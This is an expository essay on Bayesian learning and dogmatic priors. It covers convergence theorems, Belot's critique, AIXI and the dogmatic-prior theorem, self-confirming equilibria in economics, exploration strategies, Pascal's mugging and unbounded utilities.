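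The condition is easy to break. The person who is certain that the coin is fair gives probability 1 to a long-run share of exactly one-half, while someone who spreads her credence evenly over all biases gives it probability 0. The theorem does not apply to this pair, although both think every finite record possible. Cisewski and colleagues suggest that such investigators each mix a little of the other's prior into their own. Even a weight of 1% restores the guarantee that evidence will settle their dispute.

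No such concession helps with rival hypotheses that always make the same predictions. Belot imagines a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one and may be a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Suppose Ann and Ben hear only the results of the tosses. Ann starts 90% sure that the coin is a nickel and Ben starts 10% sure, whichever way it is biased. After a thousand tosses, both are practically certain that it favours heads and give heads on the next toss a probability of two-thirds, but Ann is still 90% sure that it is a nickel and Ben is still 10% sure. Doob's theorem does not cover the type of coin, because even an endless list of results would not reveal it. Ann and Ben's disagreement is also consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, since ρₙ covers only the tosses. If ρₙ covered the type of coin as well, it would never fall below 0.8. People who disagree about sceptical scenarios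 are in the same position as Ann and Ben.

### Belot's open-minded learner

Belot's main argument concerns hypotheses that a complete sequence of results would settle but no finite part of it could. One example is the hypothesis that, from some toss onwards, a coin-tossing machine will produce only tails. A head on the latest toss does not refute this, because the endless run of tails may start later, and a million tails in a row do not prove it. Belot calls a prior open-minded about such a hypothesis if, whatever the learner has seen so far, some further results would bring her credence to one-half or more and others would bring it below one-half.

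Suppose a learner gives 50% to the machine being sound, in which case it tosses fairly for ever, and 50% to its being faulty. A faulty machine also starts by tossing fairly, but before each toss it has a one in two chance of jamming, and once it jams it shows only tails. Let n be the number of tosses so far and m the position of the last head. Bayes' rule then gives

odds that the machine is faulty = ⅔ × 2ⁿ⁻²ᵐ + ⅓ × 2⁻ⁿ

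Once a head has appeared, her credence in a fault is above one-half exactly when the current run of tails is longer than the whole record up to and including the last head. Here is what happens if the heads fall on tosses 1, 4, 10 and 22:

| Tosses so far | Latest results | Credence that the machine is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a head | 33% |
| 3 | 2 tails | 58% |
| 4 | a head | 6% |
| 9 | 5 tails | 57% |
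| 10 | a head | 0.1% |
| 21 | 11 tails | 57% |
| 22 | a head | about 1 in 4 million |

If the pattern continues, heads will keep appearing forever, so the hypothesis of endless tails is false. Yet her credence in it rises above one-half infinitely often. In Belot's terms, the sequence flummoxes her.

He proved that such sequences exist for every open-minded prior and that they are typical in a sense taken from topology, which can be explained with a game. Two players take turns adding results to a record, as many at a time as they like, and continue for ever. A set of sequences is typical if the second player has a strategy that guarantees the finished sequence belongs to it, whatever the first player does. Here the second player can flummox the learner every time by adding tails on each turn until her credence passes one-half and then adding a head. The sequences on which she settles on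 the truth are therefore topologically negligible.

She nevertheless gives probability 1 to settling on the truth, by Doob's theorem, and this example shows why. If the machine is sound, a head on toss m can lead to a false alarm only if at least m + 1 tails follow it. The chance that this will happen after any head from the tenth toss onwards is less than 1 in 2,000, and it keeps halving as the record grows. If the machine is faulty, it will eventually jam and the tails will convince her.

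Belot objects to that certainty as a form of pride. He also proved that no prior reaches the truth on every sequence. Repairing a prior so that it handles one set of bad sequences creates infinitely many new ones. A sensible person might choose the best prior she can find and still think she could encounter a sequence on which it fails, but a Bayesian must give that possibility probability zero. Belot also denies that the bad sequences are merely sceptical scenarios, since observation eventually refutes every particular sequence except the true one.

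### Is the certainty a fault?

The philosopher Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 that topology is a theory of closeness and probability is a theory of rational belief, so there is no reason for a topologically large set to have a large probability. Cisewski and colleagues go further and argue that the topological standard is self-defeating. The second player in the game could also add heads until they make up 99% of the record, then tails until heads make up only 1%, and so on with more and more extreme targets. So in a typical sequence, the share of heads keeps swinging between nearly 0% and nearly 100%. A learner who gave every typical set probability 1 would be certain of these swings before the first toss, and no record could change her mind. Cisewski and colleagues would rather judge a learner's modesty by how many rivals she could come to agree with through shared evidence.

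They are right that topological size is no guide to probability. But Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, point out that Belot only needs modesty to be permissible. They compare his complaint with Bruno de Finetti's about a lottery that has one ticket for every whole number. Someone might reasonably think this lottery fair, but countable additivity forbids it, because the tickets' equal probabilities would add up to infinity if they were positive and to zero if they were zero. De Finetti therefore required only finite additivity, which means that probabilities add up over finite lists. Adam Elga also dropped countable additivity in his 2016 argument against Belot, because Doob's theorem can fail without it. Nielsen and Stewart proved that any ordinary prior has a finitely additive counterpart that agrees with it about every finite record and still gives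 positive probability to every typical set of failures.

Elga describes a learner who thinks that a coin will behave in every finite stretch as if it lands heads 90% of the time, although its long-run share of heads will be 10%, or the other way round. Suppose the long-run share really is 10%. Sooner or later she sees about 10% heads and becomes confident that the long-run share is 90%. Elga concludes that the learner can admit beforehand that she may end up wrong. Cisewski and colleagues answer that, however long she has watched, she believes the switch to the long-run share is still to come. She never expects to see a record from after the switch, so at every stage she remains confident that she is heading for the truth.

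Gong and colleagues examine how this kind of modesty affects a learner. Suppose she puts 90% of her weight on an ordinary prior and 10% on one of Nielsen and Stewart's simpler finitely additive priors, which is certain that the share of heads will swing forever. She starts with 10% credence in endless swings and 10% credence that she will be misled about them. Once the tosses depart from one particular sequence, her credence in endless swings drops to zero and stays there, and she then acts as if she had never had the doubt. If she instead uses the counterpart that matches her ordinary prior on every finite record, her credence in endless swings stays at 10% whatever she observes. She avoids overconfidence by making the hypothesis irrefutable, like the one about the soul-destroying berry.

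Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, keeps countable additivity but drops the assumption that a learner has a single prior. He represents the learner's state of mind as a set of probability functions, and she succeeds only if, from some moment on, they all give the truth a probability above one-half. Each function may be sure that it will eventually succeed even if there is no such moment. In one of his examples, the learner wonders whether a machine's sequence of results is periodic, and the machine produces only tails. Every function in her set eventually becomes confident that the sequence is periodic, but at any given time some have not yet done so. This is a more natural kind of doubt than Elga's, but in that example she never becomes confident of either answer. Weatherson therefore also wants there to be possible evidence that would make her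 confident, which rules out this set.

Zaffora Blando proves in *Pride and Probability* that if a prior gives every finite record a positive probability, success is topologically typical for any hypothesis that a finite record could verify, or that one could refute. The same is true of questions that a learner could decide in the limit, using a method that changes its answer only finitely many times. At every higher level of complexity, there are questions on which failure is typical. "The machine will eventually show only tails" is at one of these higher levels. The first result covers "no eater of the berry will ever fall ill", because one sick eater would refute it.

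This gives the forager only limited comfort. A typical sequence contains a sick eater sooner or later, so she typically succeeds by discovering that the berry is not always safe. If it is always safe, she will come to believe so only if she gave that hypothesis a positive prior. A forager who spreads her credence evenly over every possible chance of illness gives it a prior of zero. After 98 healthy eaters, she puts the chance that the next will fall ill at 1%, but she remains certain that someone eventually will.

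### Putnam's diagonal argument

She can fix this by giving some credence to "always safe", and she could do the same for any other pattern she thinks of. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no forecasting method a computer could carry out can learn every pattern a computer could generate. For any such method, a computer could generate a sequence of coin tosses by running the method before each toss. If the method gives heads a probability of one-half or more, the computer makes the next result tails, and otherwise it makes it heads. The method therefore never gives the actual result more than a 50% chance.

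Putnam's recipe can produce a simple sequence. A learner who spreads her credence evenly over all possible biases of a coin follows Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which gives the next head a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after n tosses with k heads. Her forecast starts at 1/2, so the recipe makes the first result tails. Her forecast then drops to 1/3, so the second result is heads. It returns to 1/2, so the third is tails, then falls to 2/5, so the fourth is heads. The results keep alternating forever. A person would quickly notice the pattern, but this learner never will, because she considered only coins whose tosses are independent.

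If she adds strict alternation to her list with a positive prior, she will soon predict it. But her new forecasts are still computable, so the recipe now produces another sequence that she cannot learn. She gives each result in that sequence a probability of at most one-half, so she gives the first n results together at most 1/2ⁿ and the whole infinite sequence zero. Every computable prior therefore breaks Cromwell's rule by giving probability zero to some pattern that a computer could produce. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior gives every computable pattern a positive probability, but no computer can calculate it exactly.

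### Adding hypotheses later

If no list of hypotheses can be complete, a learner may prefer to start with a short list and extend it as people suggest new ones. The ordinary Bayesian rules do not allow this, because a hypothesis missing from the original list keeps probability zero permanently. In the 1970s the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed reserving some credence for a "catch-all", the hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has yet proposed. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn later developed the idea into what they call open-minded Bayesianism. In one version, each new hypothesis gets its prior from the catch-all's share, and the learner then judges it on all the evidence so far. Another version has no explicit reserve, so the learner gives the new hypothesis a share of their present credence and reduces their credence in the older hypotheses in proportion.

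In *Bayesian learning*, De Heide (2021) presents work with Tom Sterkenburg on whether such a learner still reaches the truth once the true hypothesis is on her list. Under Wenmackers and Romeijn's rules she may not, because there can be an endless supply of hypotheses that overfit, which means they match chance patterns in past data and predict badly.

Suppose a coin is fair and the learner gives that hypothesis 50%. After ten tosses, somebody proposes that the machine was bound to produce exactly those ten results and will now produce heads for ever. She gives this hypothesis 1% from her reserve. The ten results had probability 1 under the new hypothesis and 1/1,024 under the fair coin, so the new hypothesis immediately becomes about 20 times as probable as the fair coin. The first tail refutes it, but by then someone can propose another, fitted to the longer record. Halving the prior of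 each new hypothesis does not solve the problem, because every extra toss doubles its advantage over the fair coin. The version without a reserve also fails, because if each new hypothesis gets 10% and predicts heads, the learner's forecast goes to 55% every time one is proposed and never settles at 50%.

Sterkenburg and de Heide propose giving a new hypothesis no credit for evidence the learner already has. She treats it as if it had assigned the old results the same probability she did, so a hypothesis that enters with 1% credence can gain more only by predicting later evidence. All new hypotheses must also share the catch-all's limited credence. These two rules restore the guarantee that, once the true hypothesis is on the list, her forecasts converge on its forecasts with probability 1, however the later suggestions arise.

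The drawback is that a good explanation of old facts gets no credit either. Einstein's theory would have gained no support from explaining the long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and none until observers measured the bending of starlight in 1919. This seems too strict for a theory with no adjustable parameters to fit to the data, though a learner often cannot tell how much the data shaped a stranger's hypothesis.

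The rule also doesn't protect an agent against a new hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the truth. A forager who first hears at forty that the berry destroys souls must still choose how much of her reserved probability to assign to that hypothesis, and her forty years of meals can't help her decide.

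## Dogmatic priors in agents that choose their own evidence

The learners in the convergence theorems watch coin flips that their actions don't affect, whereas the forager who avoids the red berries chooses her own evidence. Cromwell's rule doesn't help her, because a learner can give every hypothesis a positive probability, always update correctly and still keep a false belief if she never does the one thing that would expose it.

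### Agents, environments and AIXI

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents which learn from rewards, models this situation as an exchange between an agent and an environment. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which here is a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. The value of a policy, also between 0 and 1, is the average reward the agent can expect from following it from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less.

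A Bayesian agent doesn't know which environment it is in. It gives each candidate environment ν a prior weight w(ν) and makes predictions with the weighted average of them all, called a mixture and written ξ:

ξ(what the agent sees | its actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(what the agent sees | its actions)

After each step the agent adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule, and it always follows the policy with the highest value under the mixture. In 2000 Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent of this kind, AIXI, whose mixture covers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as a standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, although other agents can earn more in some environments. AIXI explores only when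 it expects the information to make up for the reward it gives up by exploring, and it stops exploring once it is certain enough.

An odd universal prior does limited harm to a learner that only makes predictions. It adds at most a fixed number of mistakes on any sequence that a computer could generate, and after that the learner predicts as well as any other. This guarantee does not extend to AIXI, because AIXI's actions affect what evidence it sees.

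### The dogmatic prior theorem

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. Take any policy π that a computer could carry out, however foolish, and any number ε above zero. There is a prior that gives positive weight to every computable environment and still makes AIXI follow π for as long as π promises an average reward above ε. The proof is short:

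1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and build one more environment, which we can call hell. While the agent does what π prescribes, hell produces observations and rewards with exactly the same probabilities as ξ. From the agent's first departure onwards, it pays a reward of 0 for ever.
2. Combine the two, with a weight of 1/2 on hell and ε/2 on ξ. Only the proportions matter, so hell has a share of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has a share of ε/(1 + ε). Every computable environment keeps some weight, because ξ is still in the mixture.
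3. Suppose the agent has followed π so far. Hell and ξ gave the same probability to everything it saw, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and hell's share is still 1/(1 + ε), whether the agent has taken ten steps or ten million.
4. If the agent continues with π, hell and ξ promise the same value, so the combined mixture promises that value too.
5. If the agent departs from π, hell pays 0 and ξ pays at most 1. The expected value of departing is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
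6. So whenever π promises more than ε, the agent's only optimal action is the one that π prescribes.

If ε is 0.1, the weight on hell is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and it stays there. Departing from π is worth at most about 0.09, so the agent keeps to π as long as π's expected value is above 0.1.

Suppose the forager's policy is to live on roots, which give her an average reward of 0.3, and never touch a red berry. Under all the ordinary hypotheses in her mixture, berries would give her 0.8, and this is correct. But these hypotheses have only 9% of her credence, so she expects a reward of about 0.07 (0.09 × 0.8) from a berry, and she eats roots for the rest of her life. Watching her neighbours thrive on berries doesn't help, because in Hell she is punished only for her own departures from the policy. Until she departs from it, Hell looks exactly like the ordinary world, including her neighbours'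 health.

Her reasoning is sound. Given her prior, staying with roots is the best choice, and she is right, as a Bayesian, not to explore at all. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but it needn't learn anything about the rewards of other policies.

The theorem implies that for every computable policy there is a prior under which AIXI earns almost exactly what that policy earns, in every environment. The policy could be to do nothing, or to predict every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and get the others wrong. An agent that is dogmatic about the second policy is right a third of the time, whereas random guessing would be right half the time. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. By this measure, AIXI is the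 most intelligent agent possible if it uses the same prior as the measure, but with a suitable dogmatic prior it scores close to the minimum.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) simulates such an agent in a small grid world. The agent lost 1 point for each step it waited. At the start it believed strongly, but not with certainty, that the squares next to it were traps where it would lose 5 points per step forever. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the whole run and never earned a positive reward.

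### What it takes to break out

The agent leaves π when π's prospects become bad enough. The berry is worth 0.07 to the forager, so if blight cuts the value of a life on roots to 0.05, she will try it. One good meal then refutes hell, since under hell every reward after a departure is 0. With ε at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the berry would be worth only 0.008, and she would put up with near-starvation before trying it.

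A weaker fear does less damage. If the weight on hell is p, the forager will stay with roots only when their expected value is at least (1 − p) times the value the ordinary hypotheses predict for berries. With roots at 0.3 and berries at 0.8, she needs a p of at least 62.5% to stay. If roots gave 0.78, a p of 2.5% would be enough, but by the ordinary hypotheses' estimate she would be missing only 0.02. In general, a fear with weight p can make her give up an improvement of at most p by that same estimate. This limit holds only if hell is no worse than 0. If losses had no floor, even a tiny p could keep her from trying berries.

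Leike and Hutter mention two kinds of agent that escape. One cares only about its next reward. In the task of predicting digits, such an agent soon becomes nearly sure when π is about to get a digit wrong. It then expects almost no reward from following π on that step, so it has almost nothing to lose by departing. The other considers only environments in which it can always get from any state to any other, and it looks further ahead as time passes. This rules out hell, which no agent can leave, and a mistake that the agent can always undo is eventually worth risking. However, the first agent cannot plan, and the second, having ruled out permanent disasters, has no protection if one exists.

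### Agents that treat their own choices as evidence

AIXI treats its own actions as inputs to the world that it chooses freely and does not try to predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can use its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. If it plays a game against what may be an exact copy of itself, its decision to cooperate is evidence that the other player will cooperate too.

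This extra source of evidence does not prevent an agent from being trapped by its prior beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment with several agents, and for any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which each agent's policy is its best choice and which correctly predict everything the agent goes on to see. The same is true of ordinary agents like AIXI. Accurate prediction constrains an agent's beliefs about what happens when it follows its policy, but not its beliefs about what would happen if it departed. Each agent can therefore believe that any departure would bring disaster, and it never tests this belief because it never departs.

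The result depends on the agents' uncertainty about rewards. Suppose instead that they play the same game repeatedly, know the rewards for every combination of moves and see all the moves. Ordinary agents whose beliefs fit what they see must then behave as in some Nash equilibrium, a pattern of play in which no agent could gain by changing only its own policy. An agent that knows the rewards cannot believe that departing from its policy leads to a hell with reward 0, though it can still be wrong about how others would respond.

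Priors also matter a great deal when an agent treats its choices as evidence. Meulemans and colleagues describe two identical agents that repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agents care only about the current round, and neither knows that the other is a copy. Each starts with some credence that the other is a copy and gives the rest to the other being an independent player, with a policy drawn from a range of possibilities. They defect until their credence in being copies exceeds one-half, and from then on they cooperate. Suppose that a quarter of the independent policies, by prior weight, would respond to defection by defecting for ever. If the agents start with 25% credence in being copies, their credence rises towards 57%, so they eventually cooperate. If they start with 15%, it approaches 41%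 and they defect for ever. They never learn that they are copies, because both remaining hypotheses predict unbroken defection.

### The river and the lightning

Economists had studied beliefs of this kind among people well before the theorem about AIXI. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each person does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything that everyone's usual behaviour reveals but may be wrong about everything else. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, asked which of these errors would survive among rational, patient people who are willing to experiment.

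Fudenberg and Levine's example comes from the code of Hammurabi, the Babylonian king. Under its second law, a man accused of a crime leapt into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he came out unhurt, the accuser was put to death for making a false charge, and the accused took the accuser's house. This deters false accusers only if they believe that the river drowns the guilty more often than the innocent. They ask why a society that could believe this would bother with rivers and witnesses, when it would be easier to teach everyone that lightning strikes criminals.

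They answer that people would soon find out that the threat of lightning is false. Suppose children grow up thinking it 90% likely that lightning strikes every thief, and that being struck is a loss of 10 while a theft is a gain of 2. A first theft then has an expected loss of 7. But if lightning does not strike thieves, each later theft brings a gain of 2, so at a probability of 10%, finding this out is worth 0.2 for each later opportunity. Anyone who is patient enough and expects more than 35 later opportunities should try one theft. Most young people would do so, survive and conclude that theft is worthwhile.

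Someone has to make a false accusation to test the belief about the river. Suppose half the people who enter the river drown, whether guilty or not, punishment is again worth −10, and a false accusation against an enemy is worth 2.

| The witness's choice | Payoff if the river spares the innocent | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Accuse the guilty person | −5 | −5 |
| Accuse an innocent enemy | −8 | −3 |

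A witness who is 90% sure that the river always spares the innocent expects to lose 2.5 by lying rather than telling the truth. If one lie would settle the question, the answer is again worth 0.2 for each later accusation, so lying is worthwhile only if she expects at least 13 more occasions to accuse someone. Hardly anyone witnesses that many serious crimes. Such crimes are especially rare in this society because the river deters criminals, half of whom drown. Young people who try crime learn, correctly, that it isn't worthwhile.

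This is why an error about something two steps away from normal behaviour can outlast an error about something one step away. In a law-abiding society, anyone can commit a crime at any time, which is one step away. A false accusation is two steps away, because someone else must commit a crime first. Potential accusers therefore rarely get the chance to make one, so learning what would happen is of little use to them and they have little reason to experiment. Fudenberg and Levine prove a general version for games in which each player moves at most once. As players live longer and become more patient, they learn what happens when they depart from normal behaviour, but they need not learn what would happen if someone else then departed too.

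Fudenberg and Levine's learners start with priors that rule nothing out, and they don't need to assign anything like a 91% probability to eternal hell. An error can survive simply because knowing the truth would seldom be useful. Fudenberg and Levine also discuss the example's limits. A witness who can arrange the crime himself can test the river as often as he likes. If people also committed some crimes for reasons other than curiosity, sufficiently patient witnesses would start to experiment, though at any fixed level of patience the superstition survives when such crimes are rare enough. People who die in the river can't use what they learned, so the model treats the players as families or gangs. The model explains how the belief could last, but not why Babylonians adopted it.

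### When the agent's own success dries up the evidence

An agent can get stuck even if it doesn't believe it will be punished and has frequent opportunities to learn. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study a firm that sets its advertising level x and observes sales of α + βx plus random noise. The firm's model of sales is correct, but it doesn't know the baseline α or the effect β, and it considers every combination of the two possible.

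Suppose the baseline α and the effect of advertising β are both really 10, and advertising at level x costs x²/2. The best level is then x = β = 10, which gives an average profit of 60. But suppose the firm believes that the baseline is 34 and the effect of advertising is 4. It sets x = 4 and expects sales of 34 + 4 × 4 = 50. Actual sales average 10 + 10 × 4, which is also 50. The firm credits the baseline with sales that came from advertising, and its profit averages only 42. It doesn't notice the mistake because its forecasts are right on average.

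The firm could discover the mistake by trying other levels. Each trial makes its estimate of β more precise, by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the distance between the level it tries and the average of its past levels. A trial one unit away therefore gives about a hundred times as much information as a trial a tenth of a unit away. As the firm's beliefs settle, its choices vary less, and the information from each trial shrinks even faster than that variation. Kaji and colleagues prove that for a broad class of smooth decision rules, including those of automated systems that maximise immediate profit, the firm almost certainly never learns the true effect. If it starts out confident enough and close to a mistaken belief like the one above, it will very probably stay close to that belief. Doob's theorem doesn't guarantee that the firm will learn β, because even an infinite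 record of these sales would not determine it.

A firm that looked ahead would value experiments for their effect on later profits, but the same three economists show in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) that it would still stop experimenting before the truth is clear. However patient the firm is, as long as it discounts the future at all, experiments eventually cost more than the information is worth. Except in special cases, the firm itself expects any strategy with a positive chance of learning the true effect to do worse than one with no chance. A rational firm may therefore choose a strategy knowing that it will never discover how well its advertising works. This result assumes that the firm's only information comes from its own choices. Data from a competitor, or an experiment that a regulator required, could change the outcome.

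### Which wrong models persist

Even if no individual has a reason to experiment, people in a society have different ideas, and some of them might do better. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) model a population in which each generation fits its theories to the previous generation's experience, and theories that lead to more rewarding actions spread. They ask whether the old behaviour persists when a few people occasionally adopt a broader theory than everyone else's.

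If the society is in a self-confirming equilibrium, it always survives. The old theory already explains everything that happens, so the newcomers' broader theory fits the data no better, and they go on acting as before. False beliefs about actions nobody takes therefore survive more easily than false beliefs about actions everyone takes.

Errors about everyday actions can also last for a while. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe people who consider only wrong theories and settle on the one that fits their experience best. For example, people who think that a progressive tax takes the same share of every pound will work too much, because they overlook the higher rate on their last pound. Their theory doesn't quite match their experience, so a newcomer's theory can fit the evidence better. She may choose a better action and prosper, and her theory then spreads. She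 may instead do no better than her neighbours, but produce evidence through her unusual actions that leads them to change their behaviour. She may also fail, because a theory that fits the data better but is still wrong can recommend a worse action.

Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest that a closed group of similar people is more likely to keep a wrong theory, since people with different tastes do different things and so produce more varied evidence. Neighbours who like berries could therefore help the forager, as long as her fear is about berries in general and not just about what they will do to her. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) examines situations where the rewards of one person's actions depend on what others do. Competition corrects wrong theories less reliably in these situations, because people with a correct theory can sometimes do worse than people with a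 wrong one.

### Making an agent explore

All the usual remedies make the agent try things that its own prior advises against. They differ in how they choose what to try.

Peter Sunehag and Hutter define an optimistic agent as one that acts as if it were in the most rewarding environment that its evidence still allows. If the forager were optimistic, she would pick a berry on her first morning, because doing so leads to a feast under some hypothesis on her list. The 91% probability she gives to hell would not affect her choice. For the same reason, she would also try every real poison that might conceivably be delicious.

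A knowledge-seeking agent values information instead of reward, and it acts when it expects the result to change its beliefs a great deal. Trying one berry would show the forager whether she is in hell. With her beliefs split 91% to 9%, that would give her about 0.44 bits of information, whereas eating another root would give her no information on that question. In Aslanides's simulations, how well such agents explored depended on what they counted as information. Agents that sought surprising observations stayed in front of a source of random noise and stopped exploring, since noise is always surprising. An agent that sought changes in its own beliefs ignored the noise. In a maze it visited nearly 99% of the squares it could reach within 200 steps, provided that its model treated each square as a separate question. Because none of these agents values rewards such as food, a useful one must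 at some point go back to pursuing them, and someone must decide when.

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp compromises by alternating between ordinary Bayesian behaviour and bursts of exploration. In every computable environment, and with any prior, the gap between its value and the best available value shrinks to zero on average. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard. The best available value is measured from the agent's current situation, so an agent can meet the standard by getting stuck in a bad situation and then doing as well as possible there. BayesExp must also take actions that it believes are very likely to reduce its reward drastically.

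Thompson sampling is a gentler method. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to its current credences, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. With a 91% weight on hell, the forager would follow π on most picks, but each pick would give her a 9% chance of choosing an ordinary hypothesis and trying the berries. She would have about a 61% chance of having tried them after ten picks and 99% after fifty. With a 99.99% weight on hell, she would take about a thousand times as long, so strong priors still have some influence. The method can be slow. In Aslanides's maze, none of 50 Thompson samplers found the reward within the first 50 steps, because each kept committing to searching the wrong place. Thompson sampling still did better than a standard learning method that explored by taking random actions. Meulemans and colleagues leave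 it to future work to adapt Thompson sampling to agents that treat their own choices as evidence.

The last remedy is for an operator to choose the agent's actions during a training period, including actions it would avoid, while the agent updates on the results as usual. One forced berry would end the forager's belief in hell. But the operator can refute only hells whose predictions the trials test. A hell could behave normally throughout the training period and punish departures from π only afterwards. A thousand forced berries would have a likelihood ratio of 1 between this hell and the ordinary world, just as twenty wet years gave the forager no evidence about droughts. If the prior gives this delayed hell a weight of 91%, the agent will go back to roots as soon as training ends. Forced trials work well for an agent whose prior favours worlds where the future resembles the training period,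 so this remedy still depends on the prior, but demands less of it.

A designer might even want a dogmatic prior. Suppose that red berries are deadly and that the forager's policy is to eat anything else. With a 91% weight on hell, no story about the benefits of red berries can make one worth more than 0.09 to her, so she will live safely as long as other food is reasonably good. If the berries are harmless, the same prior deprives her of them for life. The proof holds whether or not the threat is real or the policy is wise, and as long as she follows the policy, her experience can't show her whether the prior is protecting her or needlessly depriving her of food.

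## Catastrophic hypotheses, large stakes and tests that may be fatal

The forager avoided berries for life because she put a 91% weight on hell. A hypothesis she thinks is almost certainly false can determine her behaviour just as completely if the reward or punishment it describes is large enough. A low prior keeps her from believing such a hypothesis, but she may still act on it if she maximises expected value, because the stakes may grow faster than the probability shrinks.

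### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it prudent to believe in God. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with ten times its contents. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at one in 1,000 and declines. The mugger offers 2,000 times the contents instead, but Pascal replies that this promise is even less believable, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much money.

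The mugger then claims to have magical powers and to be able to grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers and will use them as promised at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). His wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸), so the expected return is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days

for a price of one. Pascal values every extra day as much as the last, finds no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over his wallet. He still thinks it all but certain that he will get nothing for it.

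A lower credence would not have protected him, because the mugger could have named a larger number. In Yudkowsky's version, the mugger demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. In this notation, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger, yet it takes only a few symbols to write. A simplicity prior such as Solomonoff's makes a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest description is, so adding another ^ to the number makes the threat only slightly less probable but enormously more serious.

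Some other being might kill just as many people if the victim does pay. With finite stakes, this possibility cancels the original threat only if the two probabilities match exactly. If paying is more likely to save the people than to kill them by even one part in 10⁵⁰, that difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 still outweighs everything else in the victim's life. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that the probabilities won't match, since people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. Yudkowsky thinks opposite possibilities do defeat Pascal's original wager, where every possible god offers the same infinite reward. The deaths would also take place outside the observable world, so the victim could never find out whether paying the five dollars had saved anyone.

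### When expected utility has no value

The trouble does not depend on meeting a mugger. Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered an agent that gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits its data. He assumed that a computer could calculate some positive lower bound for each of these probabilities, and that the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded. He proved that the expected utility of any action the agent has not yet tried is then undefined. The proof has four steps:

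1. List all computer programs in order, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. No program can calculate B, because B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.
2. For each program that gives an output, construct an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far. If the agent takes the untried action, this environment delivers an outcome whose utility, good or bad, is at least as large as the program's output.
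3. The probabilities of these environments have a computable lower bound, so they cannot shrink faster than every computable function. B therefore outpaces them infinitely often.
4. For infinitely many environments, then, probability multiplied by utility is at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many such terms never settles on a value.

The simplest sums of this kind are 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit, and 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, whose running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Collecting more evidence doesn't help, because the environments that cause the problem entail all the data so far and so, like White's brain in a vat, lose no probability when the data arrive.

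Two years later de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and cares about its whole sequence of perceptions. If its utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, so the agent can't prefer one action to another. De Blanc suggests that the agent could consider fewer environments, care about something other than its perceptions, or have a utility function that no computer can calculate. He thinks the simplest solution may be to bound the utility. AIXI does this by keeping its rewards between 0 and 1.

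### Limiting how much anything can matter

Suppose that nothing can be worth more to Pascal than a million wallets. A promise with a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being kept is then worth at most a ten-billionth of a wallet to him, so he can refuse it no matter how many days the mugger offers.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how a series of swaps that each look like an improvement can end badly. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%. After accepting 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

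Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, so that any sure thing is worth giving up for any chance, however tiny, of a large enough finite prize. It may be timid, so that at some point no increase in the prize justifies a slight fall in its probability. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Someone who maximises expected value is reckless if they place no upper limit on value and timid if they do.

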